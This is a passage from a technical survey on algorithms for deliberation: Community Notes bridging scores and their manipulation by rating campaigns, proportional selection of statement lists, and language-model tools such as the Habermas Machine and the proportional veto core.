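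Organised campaigns can have the same effect. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and gained helpful status within about three hours. The account that made the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and the note lost its helpful status after about a day. The Tow Center, which did the research, found at least 20 other such appeals by this channel and one other.

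A rule that requires support from both sides makes it hard to get a bad note published but fairly easy to suppress a good one, which may take only a few accounts. Laprevotte used his own reconstruction of X's main algorithm to simulate attacks by established accounts on 10,000 published notes and 10,000 pending ones. A single hostile rating per note removed 24% of the published notes, and five removed 66%. Five friendly ratings per note got only 4% of the pending notes published.

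### Notes that never get enough ratings

Most notes never appear at all. The penalty on intercepts is partly responsible, because it pulls the score of a note with few ratings towards zero. Laprevotte shows that if a note has k ratings, and these are on average r higher than the rater's generosity and viewpoint would predict, then

iₙ = r × k / (k + 8.97)

This has the same effect as giving every new note about nine imaginary ratings with no sign of helpfulness. To reach an intercept of 0.40, the average r must be at least 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k):

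| Ratings | Average needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.12 |
| 9 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.44 |

With five ratings the target is almost impossible to reach, since ratings only run from 0 to 1. Oddly, the formula also allows a favourable rating to disqualify a note. For example, a note with 20 ratings and an average of 0.58 has an intercept of just over 0.40. Another rater then calls it helpful, but because this rater is generous, the rating is only 0.2 above the prediction. The intercept falls to 0.394, and the note no longer qualifies.

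To estimate how many notes are stuck for lack of ratings, Laprevotte looked at the 529,847 notes with the status "needs more ratings" that passed every main test in his reconstruction except the 0.40 threshold. None of them leaned too far to one side. For 178,783 (33.7%), the average r was already at least 0.40, so they would qualify if they received enough further ratings of the same kind.

Among the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 44% received no more ratings from established raters after the first day, and 69% received none after the third.

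These figures don't show that X wrongly withheld 178,783 good notes. A note with only a handful of ratings can have a high average by luck, which the penalty guards against. The reconstruction is also imperfect, as it passes only 78% of the notes that X's main algorithm published. But some of the unpublished notes seem good enough to publish. Laprevotte tested a rule that publishes a note if its evidence is at least as strong as that of five earlier published notes, on measures such as support and opposition from each side. Applied to 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule selected 35,945 that X had not published. When X asked randomly chosen users to rate notes, 86% of their ratings for these additions were "helpful", compared with 91% for X's own selection. The rule is easier to manipulate, since five coordinated accounts could get 18% of pending notes published instead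 of 4%.

X also tried to fix the problem in November 2025, when it introduced a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. A comment submitted to Meta's Oversight Board (2025), which reviews the company's content decisions, links the change to public criticism that notes appear too slowly. Since the change, X has published about 10.7% of new notes in Laprevotte's data, hardly more than the 10% that Chuai and colleagues found for earlier years.

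### Whether vague statements score higher

Critics suspect that bridging scores favour vague statements. Drivers and cyclists might both approve "make the road work for everyone", because each group can read its own plan into it. Politicians often use ambiguous wording to get a compromise through and postpone the argument about details.

Dong and colleagues tested the idea by measuring ambiguity as disagreement about what a text means in practice. They take a list of concrete cases and ask a varied set of raters whether the text permits each case and whether it prohibits it. If x is the share of answers, over both questions, that treat the case as permitted, then

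disagreement = 4 × x × (1 − x)

The disagreement on a case is 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of raters who say the text permits it. It is 0 if all raters give the same answer and 1 if they are evenly split. The ambiguity of the text is the average disagreement over all cases. Suppose the case is closing the riverside road on a Sunday. If half the raters say "make the road work for everyone" permits this, the disagreement is 1. If 95% say "close it at weekends" permits it, the disagreement is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19.

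Because this takes a lot of human effort, Dong and colleagues used language models to generate the cases and simulate the raters. They then compared ambiguity with the minimum-approval score in four Polis conversations, the 2015 Taiwanese one about Uber and three from Austria's 2022 citizens' assembly on climate policy. None showed a stable tendency for ambiguous statements to score higher, and in the Austrian conversation about energy they tended to score slightly lower.

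They also studied statements that the Habermas Machine, an AI system described in a later section, had written for small groups of British participants who disagreed about a political question. Fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, and more were neutral or agreed only slightly, but the share who disagreed changed little. Ambiguity seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

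This is useful evidence against the suspicion, but it is not decisive. In a check on 20 university speech policies, the simulated raters' ambiguity scores correlated at only 0.48 with human raters' scores. Errors that large would hide a weak relationship. Most of the people who wrote the statements also had no reason to aim for a high score. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) warns that once a platform rewards bridging, users may post content purely to rank well, and that bridging systems built on language models may promote generic content with broad appeal but little substance.

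Triviality is a separate problem from vagueness, because a trivial statement can be clear. "The road should have no potholes" would probably get a high bridging score and a low ambiguity score, but it would not help settle the dispute about cars. Ovadya and Thorburn make a similar point about social media, where promoting puppy videos would increase diverse approval without improving political debate.

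### Whether bridging buries legitimate conflict

A more political objection is that some conflicts ought to stay visible. Clyde (2022) argues in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* that a system built to reduce polarization may treat disagreement as the problem, and so soften or silence dissenting views. He asks whether climate campaigners should tone down alarming news to appeal to more people, and writes that "sometimes extremes are good and necessary to move society forward". Many demands for change are at first supported by one group and firmly opposed by another, and a bridging score ranks such demands at the bottom.

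A council's rule for using the scores can favour the status quo, even though the formulas themselves don't. In the riverside road example, the proposals to close the road permanently and to keep it open on weekdays both score zero. If the council acts only on high-scoring statements and there are none, the road stays as it is, and the group that likes the present arrangement gets its way.

There is some evidence that bridging can hide divisive subjects. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues studied 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple bridging score raised the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking, but it could push down links about controversial topics. With the minimum-approval score, for example, if the best article about abortion gets 40% approval from the less favourable side and an ordinary recipe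 gets 80%, the recipe ranks higher. Ranking articles only against others on the same topic would avoid this. A consultation about a single question is less prone to the problem, although statements on its easier sub-questions could still outrank those on harder ones.

Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging is meant to make conflict more productive, not to remove it or make everyone think alike. They want people to be able to oppose each other while still understanding and respecting the other side. They also argue that critics should compare bridging with current practice. Social media platforms mostly rank content by how much attention it attracts, which can reward outrage, and nobody scrutinised that practice as closely before adopting it.

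They concede, however, that destructive conflict may sometimes drive social change, and that some people think certain divides, such as those with groups that reject human rights, should not be bridged at all. Bridging can also form around a shared prejudice, as when people on the left and right both dislike the same disadvantaged minority. If that minority is too small to form an opinion group, none of the three formulas would protect it.

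The comparison with the status quo is a good defence of bridging in social media feeds, where posts have to be shown in some order. It is a weaker defence in a public consultation, because the organiser doesn't have to choose a single ranking. Polis reports list the statements typical of each group as well as those with support across groups. A council that reads both lists would learn that the cycle lane has the broadest support and that everyone in group 2 wants the road open on weekdays.

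## Choosing a short list that represents everyone

A bridging score measures each statement separately, so the top three statements may all have the same supporters. A council that can read only three statements may prefer a list on which as many residents as possible find something they agree with, and to get one it has to judge the list as a whole.

Choosing a short list of statements is the same problem as electing a committee, for which researchers already had a theory. In one common type of committee election, voters cast approval ballots and k candidates win seats. Halpern and colleagues observed in their work on Polis that the mathematics stays the same when statements replace candidates and agree votes replace approvals. Disagree and pass votes both count as not approving.

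### Justified representation

When n participants share a list of k statements, an equal share is one statement for every n/k participants. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) turned this idea into a guarantee. A list satisfies justified representation if, in every group of at least n/k participants who all approve the same statement, at least one member approves a statement on the list.

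For the riverside road, n is 100 and k is 3, so n/k is 33.3 and a group needs at least 34 people. The list of the three most approved statements, B ("close it at weekends"), E ("close it on summer evenings") and A ("close it to cars permanently"), fails because the 34 residents who approve nothing on it all approve D ("keep it open on weekdays"). Anyone with the full vote matrix can check a list by counting, for each omitted statement, the supporters who approve nothing on the list. This check covers every possible group, so unlike the lowest approval rate, it doesn't depend on an algorithm that finds opinion groups.

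The threshold could be only slightly lower. If four groups of 25 each want a different statement, a list of three has to leave one group out, so no rule can guarantee a place to every group of 25. A stricter version of justified representation protects every group larger than n/(k + 1), which here means at least 26 people.

It is also not always possible for every member of every large enough group to approve something on the list. Suppose nine people need a list of three statements. Persons 1, 2 and 3 approve statement a, persons 3, 4 and 5 approve b, persons 5, 6 and 7 approve c, and persons 7, 8 and 9 approve d. Each statement has exactly n/k = 3 supporters, at least one of whom approves nothing else, so satisfying everyone would take all four statements.

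### Covering the most unrepresented people first

A greedy method always satisfies justified representation. It starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the statement with the most supporters among people who don't yet approve anything on the list.

1. B has the most supporters, 63, so it goes on the list. That leaves three people in group 1 and 34 in group 2.
2. All 34 in group 2 approve D. No other statement has as many supporters among the 37 people left, so D comes next.
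3. The last three people all approve A.

The list B, D, A covers all 100 residents, while B, E, A covers 66.

To see why the method never fails, suppose that at the end at least n/k people all approved the same statement but approved nothing on the list. Adding that statement at any step would have covered all of them, so each statement the method chose instead must have covered at least n/k new people. The k chosen statements would then cover all n participants, which contradicts the assumption that some people approved nothing on the list.

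The greedy list doesn't always cover as many people as possible. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) shows that it covers at least 63% as many people as the best list of the same length, or at least 70% for a list of three. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee more than 63% for lists of every length.

### Proportional approval voting

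Justified representation guarantees a large group only one statement, regardless of its size. Suppose 80 of 100 people approve the same ten statements, the other 20 approve a different ten, and the list has ten places. Choosing the statements with the most approvals gives all ten places to the 80. Justified representation rules this out, but it accepts any split that gives each group at least one place, even one for the 80 and nine for the 20.

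Aziz and colleagues therefore also define extended justified representation. For every whole number ℓ from 1 to k, if at least ℓ × n/k participants agree on at least ℓ statements, at least one of them must approve ℓ or more statements on the list. In the example, the 80 people are entitled to eight places and the 20 to two, which leaves only one possible split.

The condition "at least one of them" is stronger than it looks because the rule also applies to every subgroup. The members who approve fewer than ℓ statements on the list also form a group that agrees on ℓ statements, so there must be fewer than ℓ × n/k of them.

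Proportional approval voting always produces such a list. The Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele proposed it in the 1890s. A participant who approves j statements on the list contributes

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/j

to its score, and the list with the highest total wins. Each further statement that a person approves adds less, so a place is worth more when it goes to people who have little on the list so far. For the riverside road:

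| Statements on the list that a resident approves | Contribution | Residents, list B, E, A | Residents, list B, D, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 37 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 63 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 57 | 0 |
| Total score | | 115.5 | 131.5 |

No other list of three scores more than 130.5, so proportional approval voting chooses the same list as the greedy method here. The two can differ on longer lists, because the greedy method has no rule for filling the remaining places once it has covered everyone.

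Finding the list with the highest score is NP-hard, but an organiser can get the guarantee without it. In *A Polynomial-time Algorithm to Achieve Extended Justified Representation*, Aziz and Huang (2017) start with any list and repeatedly make the swap that raises the score most, stopping when no swap adds at least 1/(2k³). If the starting list is B, E, A, replacing E with D loses 21 points and gains 37, so one swap is enough.

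To see why this works, suppose a participant approves j statements on the list. Removing any one of them lowers the score by 1/j for that participant, so these reductions add up to 1. Across all participants they add up to at most n, so removing at least one of the k statements lowers the score by no more than n/k. Now suppose the list violates the extended guarantee. Then ℓ × n/k people agree on ℓ statements, but each approves fewer than ℓ on the list. One of their shared statements must be missing, and adding it would raise the score by at least 1/ℓ for each of them, or at least n/k in total. Swapping it for the statement whose removal lowers the score least therefore can't lower the score overall, and Aziz and Huang prove that some swap always raises it by the required amount.

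Thiele also proposed a shortcut that builds the list one statement at a time, always adding the one that raises the score most. Sweden briefly used it in the early 1900s. The shortcut can violate even the basic form of justified representation.

A stricter guarantee, called EJR+, is easier to check than the extended one. It gives a group of ℓ × n/k people a claim if they all approve one omitted statement, even if they don't agree on ℓ statements. To find a violation, an analyst counts the supporters of each omitted statement who approve fewer than ℓ statements on the list. The method of equal shares, covered in a later section, always finds a list that satisfies EJR+.

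### Balanced representation

Some poor lists satisfy even EJR+. Suppose 70 residents of seven streets need a list of seven statements. All 70 approve "make the road safer", and the ten residents of each street also approve a statement about their own street. A list with the safety statement and six statements that nobody approves would satisfy EJR+, because everyone approves one statement on it and no omitted statement has the 20 supporters needed to entitle a group to a second.

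*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) describes the same weakness in basic justified representation. On a list of seven statements, two very popular ones may be enough to satisfy it, leaving the other five places unconstrained.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues closed this gap with balanced justified representation, which they define in *Generative Social Choice* (2023). An organiser must be able to assign every participant to one statement on the list, with the same number of people per statement up to rounding. There must then be no group of n/k or more people who all approve some statement but don't approve the one assigned to them. (The full definition uses ratings, and this is the version for yes-or-no votes.)

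In the street example, only ten people can be assigned to the safety statement. The other 60 who approve it would be assigned to statements they don't approve, so the list fails. A balanced list needs at least six of the seven street statements. The list B, D, A for the riverside road passes because 34 residents can be assigned to D, 33 to A and 33 to B, and all of them approve their statement.

Balance matters most when readers treat the list as a picture of public opinion. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), points out that without balance, a list can give equal space to an opinion and its opposite even if one has far more support. But the balanced guarantee counts only one statement per person, and neither it nor the extended guarantee implies the other. *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2026) proposes another guarantee of this kind, which also requires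 the chosen options to represent groups of equal size.

### What the guarantees leave out

The threshold is a sharp cut-off. If one of the 34 unrepresented residents had also approved B, the list B, E, A would satisfy justified representation with 33 people left out. A group that makes up 5% of participants has no claim to representation unless the list has at least 20 places. On a shorter list, an organiser who wants to protect a particular small group will have to reserve a place for it.

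People also have no claim if they don't all approve the same statement. Suppose the 34 residents had each written their own version of "keep it open" and approved only that one. Every version would have a single supporter, and B, E, A would pass. This could easily happen on a platform where people see only a fraction of the statements and near-duplicates split the votes. A group could also lose its claim if a moderator rejected the one statement its members agreed on. Gelauff advises organisers to make a conscious decision about how to admit new statements, preferably in advance, and to document it.

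None of these guarantees takes opposition into account. The list B, D, A includes A, which nobody in group 2 approves, and D, which nobody in group 1 approves. It omits the cycle lane (C), which had the highest bridging score. The list A, C, D includes the cycle lane and also covers all 100 residents, but it scores slightly lower under proportional approval voting, at 128.5.

A representative list therefore suits a council that wants to know what residents think, but the bridging score is probably more useful for finding out what it could build without strong opposition.

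### Why a fixed plan of questions fails

So far, we have assumed that every resident votes on every statement. In the 2015 Taiwanese consultation about Uber, the 1,921 participants voted on an average of only about 10.57 of the 197 statements each, or 5%. Each statement therefore received about 103 votes on average, enough for a rough estimate of its approval rate.

Approval rates aren't enough to choose a representative list, though, because they don't show whether the people who approve one statement also approve another. Measuring that directly requires people who have voted on both. If each participant votes on ten random statements out of 197, the chance that they vote on both statements in a given pair is 1 in 429, so only four or five of the 1,921 participants will have done so. The chance of voting on every statement is about 1 in 10,000 for a given set of three, so probably nobody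 has done it, and about 1 in a trillion for a given list of eight.

Filling in the missing votes with estimates doesn't solve this problem, since the estimates already assume something about which statements have the same supporters.

Halpern and colleagues prove that this difficulty affects any plan that fixes in advance which statements people will see. According to Lindeboom and colleagues, this result implies that the number of votes needed grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the number of statements would then multiply the votes needed by about 2,000. These are worst cases. Real opinions may be more regular, but an organiser can't tell from the sparse votes whether they are.

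### Choosing questions as the votes come in

Halpern and colleagues' solution is to use the votes of earlier participants to decide what later ones see. Their method is a version of the swapping procedure for proportional approval voting:

1. Start with any list of k statements.
2. Show each new participant the whole list, together with a few statements that are not on it. If people can vote on 20 statements and the list has eight, there is room for 12 others, so 16 different sets cover all 197 statements.
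3. Use these votes to estimate how much each possible swap would raise the score.
4. Make a swap if the estimated gain is large enough, and repeat the process with new participants. Stop when no swap gains enough.

This avoids the trillion-to-one problem because everyone votes on the full current list. To improve that list, the organiser measures only the necessary overlaps between sets of statements. The final list satisfies extended justified representation with high probability.

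The number of votes needed now grows only slightly faster than the number of statements, but it still grows with the sixth power of the list's length. For a list of eight, that is a factor of more than 260,000. If the organiser protects only groups somewhat larger than ℓ × n/k, the sixth power becomes a third power, and the factor drops to 512. In tests on data from Polis and Reddit, the method produced representative lists even though participants voted on only a small share of the statements. The formula therefore seems to greatly overestimate the votes needed in ordinary conversations.

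Polis already chooses statements adaptively, but for other purposes, and it doesn't show any one person a whole candidate list. The new method would require changing how Polis picks statements, and participants would cast many of their votes on the current list. A statement that arrives after the last swap would have no chance of being chosen.

### Tests with few votes and wrong answers

Lindeboom and colleagues adapt the greedy method in the same way. At each step, they show a random sample of participants the statements already chosen and some others, then add the statement that seems to cover the most new people. With 1,000 statements, a list of eight and 20 statements per set, their formula requires 432,920 votes for a 95% chance of reaching 85% of the greedy method's usual guarantee. With 433 or more participants, asking everyone about every statement would take more votes than that.

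The researchers tested the method on 18 completed Polis conversations and 100 artificial ones, using lists of eight statements. Because they couldn't ask the original participants further questions, they first had to fill in the missing votes. With all votes available, the better of their two coverage methods covered on average 8.6% more people in the Polis conversations than a version of proportional approval voting, and 6.3% more than taking the most popular statements. Proportional approval voting aims to give large groups several places on the list rather than to cover as many people as possible, so its lower coverage doesn't make it a worse method.

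The researchers then limited the number of votes and made some of them wrong. The table compares each method's coverage under these conditions with its coverage with every vote and no errors.

| Votes available | No wrong answers | 10% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 95–97% |
| About five sets of 20 per person | about 95% | 85–95% |
| About one set of 20 per person | 85–95% | 70–80% |

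Twenty votes per person is realistic, since the median participant in Gelauff's Polis conversations cast 32.5. Five sets would be too many for most people. An error rate of 10% may be too low, because visitors to the French election site reversed their answer 21% of the time when they saw the same pair of proposals again. Comparing two proposals is harder than agreeing or disagreeing with one statement, but the reversals suggest that organisers should not rely on a single short set of votes from each person.

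The experiments measure only coverage. A method can cover 90% of participants and still violate justified representation on a list of ten, if the remaining 10% all agree with the same statement.

### Statements with known positions

People may need to answer far fewer questions if their approvals follow a simple pattern. In *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information*, Springham, Elkind and colleagues (2025) study options that lie along a line, where each participant approves everything within some range. The answer to a question such as "would you accept only options between these two?" can then settle a participant's votes on many options at once. With 1,000 options, about 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find both ends of a participant's range, because each answer halves the possible positions of one end.

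In *Multiwinner Voting with Spatial Preferences under Incomplete Information*, Springham, Elkind and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to several issues and to the stricter EJR+ guarantee. They guess a list, locate each participant's limits among a small set of reference options, and count how many people could have a complaint. If the counts are low enough, the list is certain to satisfy EJR+. If not, they ask everyone for their full preferences and compute a new list. With enough participants, the average number of questions per person depends on the number of issues and the length of the list, but not on the number of options.

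However, someone has to assign every option a position on every issue beforehand. That seems feasible for projects that differ mainly in cost and location. If the options are statements in participants' own words, the organiser would be deciding in advance what the disagreement is about, which is what a platform like Polis is used to find out.

### A small sample that answers everything

An organiser can instead ask a few randomly chosen people about every statement, as in a citizens' assembly. Kehne (2026), in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, studies how many people must be asked to find a list that represents the whole population. In the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors, this number grows at least as fast as k³ and at most as fast as k⁴.

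The difficult cases are populations that split into about k separate groups of nearly equal size, each with its own statement. If at least one statement has broad support, the number of ballots needed grows only with k². Kehne also drew random samples of 10 to 250 ballots from five participatory budgeting elections in Warsaw and Amsterdam, ignoring project costs. Although most of these elections were chosen because they looked difficult, the usual proportional methods needed far fewer ballots than the theory requires.

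Sampling can't provide the stricter guarantee for groups larger than n/(k + 1). Suppose 17 people need a list of three statements, and they form three groups of four and one group of five, each with its own statement. Since 17/4 is 4.25, only the group of five is large enough for the guarantee to apply. A sample that missed just one member of that group would show four groups of four, so the organiser would have to ask all 17 people.

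For a similar reason, no fixed sample size is enough to check whether a given list satisfies even the ordinary guarantee. The list B, E, A fails because 34 residents have a complaint, but it would pass if only 33 did, and a sample can't reliably distinguish 34 from 33. An organiser can use a sample to find a list that is very probably representative, but may not be able to use one to settle a dispute over a list someone else has proposed.

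### Proposing a list and waiting for objections

*Learning Proportional Committees from Violation Feedback* (Connor, 2026) describes a method that uses no ballots. The organiser proposes a list, and any group with a valid complaint names an omitted statement that all its members approve. The organiser then proposes a new list, keeping that statement on it and on every later list.

For basic justified representation, this process ends after at most k objections. A group can object only if its members approve nothing on the current list. That list contains every statement from earlier objections, so nobody can belong to two objecting groups. Each group has at least n/k members, so there can be at most k of them. Connor proves the same limit for a stronger guarantee, under which any ℓ × n/k people who all approve an omitted statement must together approve at least ℓ statements on the list.

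If the council proposes B, E, A for the riverside road, the 34 residents object and name D. The council can then propose D, B, E, which leaves three people without a statement, too few to object.

The limit of k holds however many participants or statements there are. EJR+ can require more rejected lists, because the organiser can't always keep every statement that a group has named. Connor's best method for it may need more than 170 rejected lists when k is 8, and the organiser must learn who is objecting as well as what they want.

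The theory assumes that all objections are honest and that every group with a valid complaint comes forward. Thirty-four neighbours might come forward together at a public meeting. On a platform with thousands of strangers, people with the same complaint may never find each other, so someone with access to the votes would have to object on their behalf.

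## Writing a statement a divided group can accept

A short list can contain only statements that somebody has submitted. Residents might accept a plan that closes the riverside road only on summer weekends and adds a cycle lane, but if nobody submitted it, none of the methods described so far can return it. Referendums have the same limitation. Fish, Gölz and colleagues point out in *Generative Social Choice* that the 2016 Brexit ballot offered only the status quo or a clean break, so an intermediate arrangement could not win even if more people would have supported it.

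Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce new text, can write new statements. They can also predict how a person would judge a statement they have never seen, based on what that person has already written about the topic. Both abilities matter because people can't read and rank hundreds of drafts.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure for a group of about five people and a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

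1. Each participant has five minutes to write down an opinion in private. The average length is 65 words.
2. A language model turns the opinions into many candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, and a voting rule, the Schulze rule, picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
4. Participants see several of these winners and rank them. The Schulze rule picks one, this time from the real rankings.
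5. Each participant privately writes a criticism of the winning statement. The system then produces revised statements that take the criticisms into account, and participants rank those too.
6. Participants choose between the first winner and the revised winner.

One question takes about 15 minutes. Participants never talk to each other, only to the mediator, a practice that professional mediators call caucus mediation.

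The Schulze rule picks the text that beats every other text by a majority, if there is one. If majorities form a cycle, it compares chains of victories, where each chain is only as strong as its weakest victory. Suppose nine people rank three texts. Four rank them a-b-c, three b-c-a and two c-a-b. Then a beats b by 6 to 3, b beats c by 7 to 2, and c beats a by 5 to 4. The direct victory of c over a has a strength of 5, but the chain from a to b to c has a strength of 6, so the rule puts a above c. It also puts a above b, because the direct victory of a over b has a strength of 6 and the chain from b to c to a has a strength of 5. Therefore a wins.

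Tessler and colleagues chose this rule because near-identical drafts don't split the vote under it. A language model that writes many drafts from the same opinions will produce many that are nearly identical.

### Experiments with British participants

More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the research. The main comparisons were:

| Comparison | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
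| Machine's statement or a human mediator's | 439 | 56% preferred the machine's |
| Revised statement or the first one | 1,692 | 64–68% preferred the revised one |
| Agreement within groups before and after using the machine | 1,692 | up about 8 points |
| Agreement before and after only reading each other's opinions | 372 | no change |

The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus for every statement the group preferred, so the result doesn't show that the machine outperforms professionals. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words against 105), but participants endorsed them more strongly even when the researchers adjusted for length. A panel of 155 outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no more likely to include the minority's view.

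To check whether people preferred a revised statement simply because they had put work into it, the researchers had another 245 participants write criticisms and then compare statements that used those criticisms with statements that ignored them. The groups ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher, so the criticisms improved the text.

The agreement score is the share of a group on one side of the question minus the share on the other. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority raises it by 40 points, so an average rise of 8 points is equivalent to one person switching in one of every five groups. That is a modest effect, and participants reported no change of view in 60% of rounds. The effect may not depend on AI, because an exploratory analysis found that views converged about as much in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

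In April and May 2023, the researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the British population. Small groups discussed the same nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions. On five questions, opinion moved in the same direction across the groups. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert testimony, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group with false beliefs could agree on a false statement.

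### How far minority views shaped the text

To measure each side's influence, Tessler and colleagues converted every opinion and group statement into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. They then placed each text on a line from "agree" to "disagree" for the question being discussed. If a group statement lies 30% of the way from the majority's opinions to the minority's, the minority has a weight of 0.3.

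People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight in the first statements was also 0.29. After the criticisms, their weight rose to 0.36, probably because the first statement mostly satisfied the majority, so the most useful criticism came from the minority.

Opinions nevertheless moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20 to 26%. The measure of influence is also rough. Participants' positions on the line had a correlation of only 0.64 with the positions they reported in the survey. An average weight of 0.36 also doesn't rule out that some groups ignored their minority completely.

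Some critics object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to argue. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several positions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement. This defence is reasonable, but it means a council can't tell from high approval of a statement whether residents agree on what to do.

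### The proportional veto core

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object to the Schulze rule because a text that 51% of a group rank first wins even if the other 49% rank it last. The rule's resistance to near-duplicates can make this worse. Suppose the model writes 99 neutral statements that everyone regards as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, it wins however many neutral ones there are. Minorities had influence on average in the British experiments, but Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee for every group.

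Their proposal is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every coalition blocking power in proportion to its size. A coalition with 30% of the participants can block a text if there is a set containing more than 70% of the alternatives that all its members prefer to that text. In general, a coalition T blocks a text if its members all prefer the same set S of alternatives to it, and

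share of alternatives in S > 1 − share of participants in T.

The core consists of the texts that no coalition can block. Small coalitions can block only the texts they like least, and larger coalitions can block more.

Suppose a model writes ten plans for the riverside road, from plan 1 (always closed to cars) to plan 10 (always open). The 60 residents in group 1 prefer lower-numbered plans and the 40 in group 2 prefer higher-numbered ones.

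| Coalition | Must all prefer more than | Can block |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (60%) | 40% of the plans | plans 6 to 10 |
| Group 2 (40%) | 60% of the plans | plans 1 to 3 |

Only plans 4 and 5 are in the core. The Schulze rule would instead pick plan 1, because a majority prefers it to each of the others. Unlike most bridging scores, the core also doesn't need an algorithm to find opinion groups, since any set of people can form a coalition.

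The core can be empty when the supply of possible texts is unlimited. Chooi and colleagues therefore add a small tolerance, ε, to the right-hand side of the condition, which makes blocking harder. A text's score is the smallest ε at which no group can block it, and a higher score means the text is further from common ground. Plans 4 and 5 score 0. Group 2 prefers 90% of the plans to plan 1 and needs more than 60% to block it, so plan 1 scores 0.3.

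### Finding such a text by repeated vetoes

Nobody can list every possible text, but an organiser can draw a sample from the language model. Chooi and colleagues' algorithm then works as follows:

1. Draw a number of texts from the model.
2. Pick a participant at random and remove the remaining text that this person likes least.
3. Repeat step 2 until one text is left.

With the ten plans for the road, group 1 casts about 60% of the vetoes and removes plans from the open end. The other 40% remove plans from the closed end. Nine vetoes therefore typically leave something close to plan 4 or 5.

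One part of the proof shows that no coalition among the people asked can block the final text. Each member of the coalition removed a text while the final one was still available, so each prefers the final text to the one they removed. This means that none of the texts the coalition removed can be one that all its members prefer to the final text. If there were 100 texts at the start and the coalition cast 30 of the 99 vetoes, its members can all prefer at most 100 − 30 − 1 = 69 texts to the final one, which is too few to block it. The rest of the proof shows that a large enough sample of texts and people represents all of them.

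The number of texts and vetoes grows roughly with 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the number of participants or possible texts. Chooi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, because two texts may have almost equal support, and distinguishing a share of 50% + ε from one of 50% − ε takes about 1/ε² observations.

With ε = 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the worst-case formula still requires about 10,800 texts and as many vetoes. The first person would have to find the worst of all these texts. Comparing two texts at a time is easier for participants, but would take about 58 million comparisons in total. Generating a good text is much easier than identifying one, since a sample of 30 has at least a 95% chance of containing one. In practice, an organiser would use a much smaller sample, or use a model to predict the vetoes.

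### A comparison in simulation

Chooi and colleagues tested the methods on small samples of simulated people. For each of six political topics, a language model played 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each of them, and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. Each method then chose a text using only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. The table gives the average ε of the chosen text against the full population, in percentage points (lower is better).

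| Method | Abortion | Average of six topics |
|---|---|---|
| A veto method similar to the one above | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borda points | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Schulze rule | 1.08 | 0.47 |
| New text by a model that saw the statements and rankings | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| New text by a model that saw only the topic | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| A random statement | 6.09 | 1.80 |
| Plurality (most first places) | 8.65 | 3.37 |

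A score of 1 point means that a coalition able to block the text would lose that power if about one participant in 100 left it. The veto method should do best on this measure because it was designed for it. It is more informative that the Schulze rule does nearly as well. The case against the Schulze rule therefore rests mainly on what it allows in the worst case. Plurality voting is a problem because it did worse than picking a statement at random.

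Model-written texts did well in a mixed population but badly in a one-sided one. When all the simulated people were conservatives, a text on abortion by a model that knew only the topic scored 27.75 points, where lower is better. A model given descriptions of the 20 people scored 10.65, compared with 17.51 for a random statement and 0.13 for the veto method. The models seem to have written for the general public instead of the group. All these results depend on simulated preferences, and real people may disagree in less predictable ways.

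### Blocking power depends on the text generator

The main weakness of the proportional veto core is that a group's power to block texts depends on how often the model tends to produce them. In the road example, each of the ten plans was equally likely. Suppose instead that the model writes each of plans 1 to 5 only 4% of the time and each of plans 6 to 10 16% of the time. Group 1 can now block only plans 8 to 10, while group 2 can block plans 1 to 6, which leaves only plan 7. The outcome has moved from a compromise on the closed side to one on the open side, although no resident has changed their mind.

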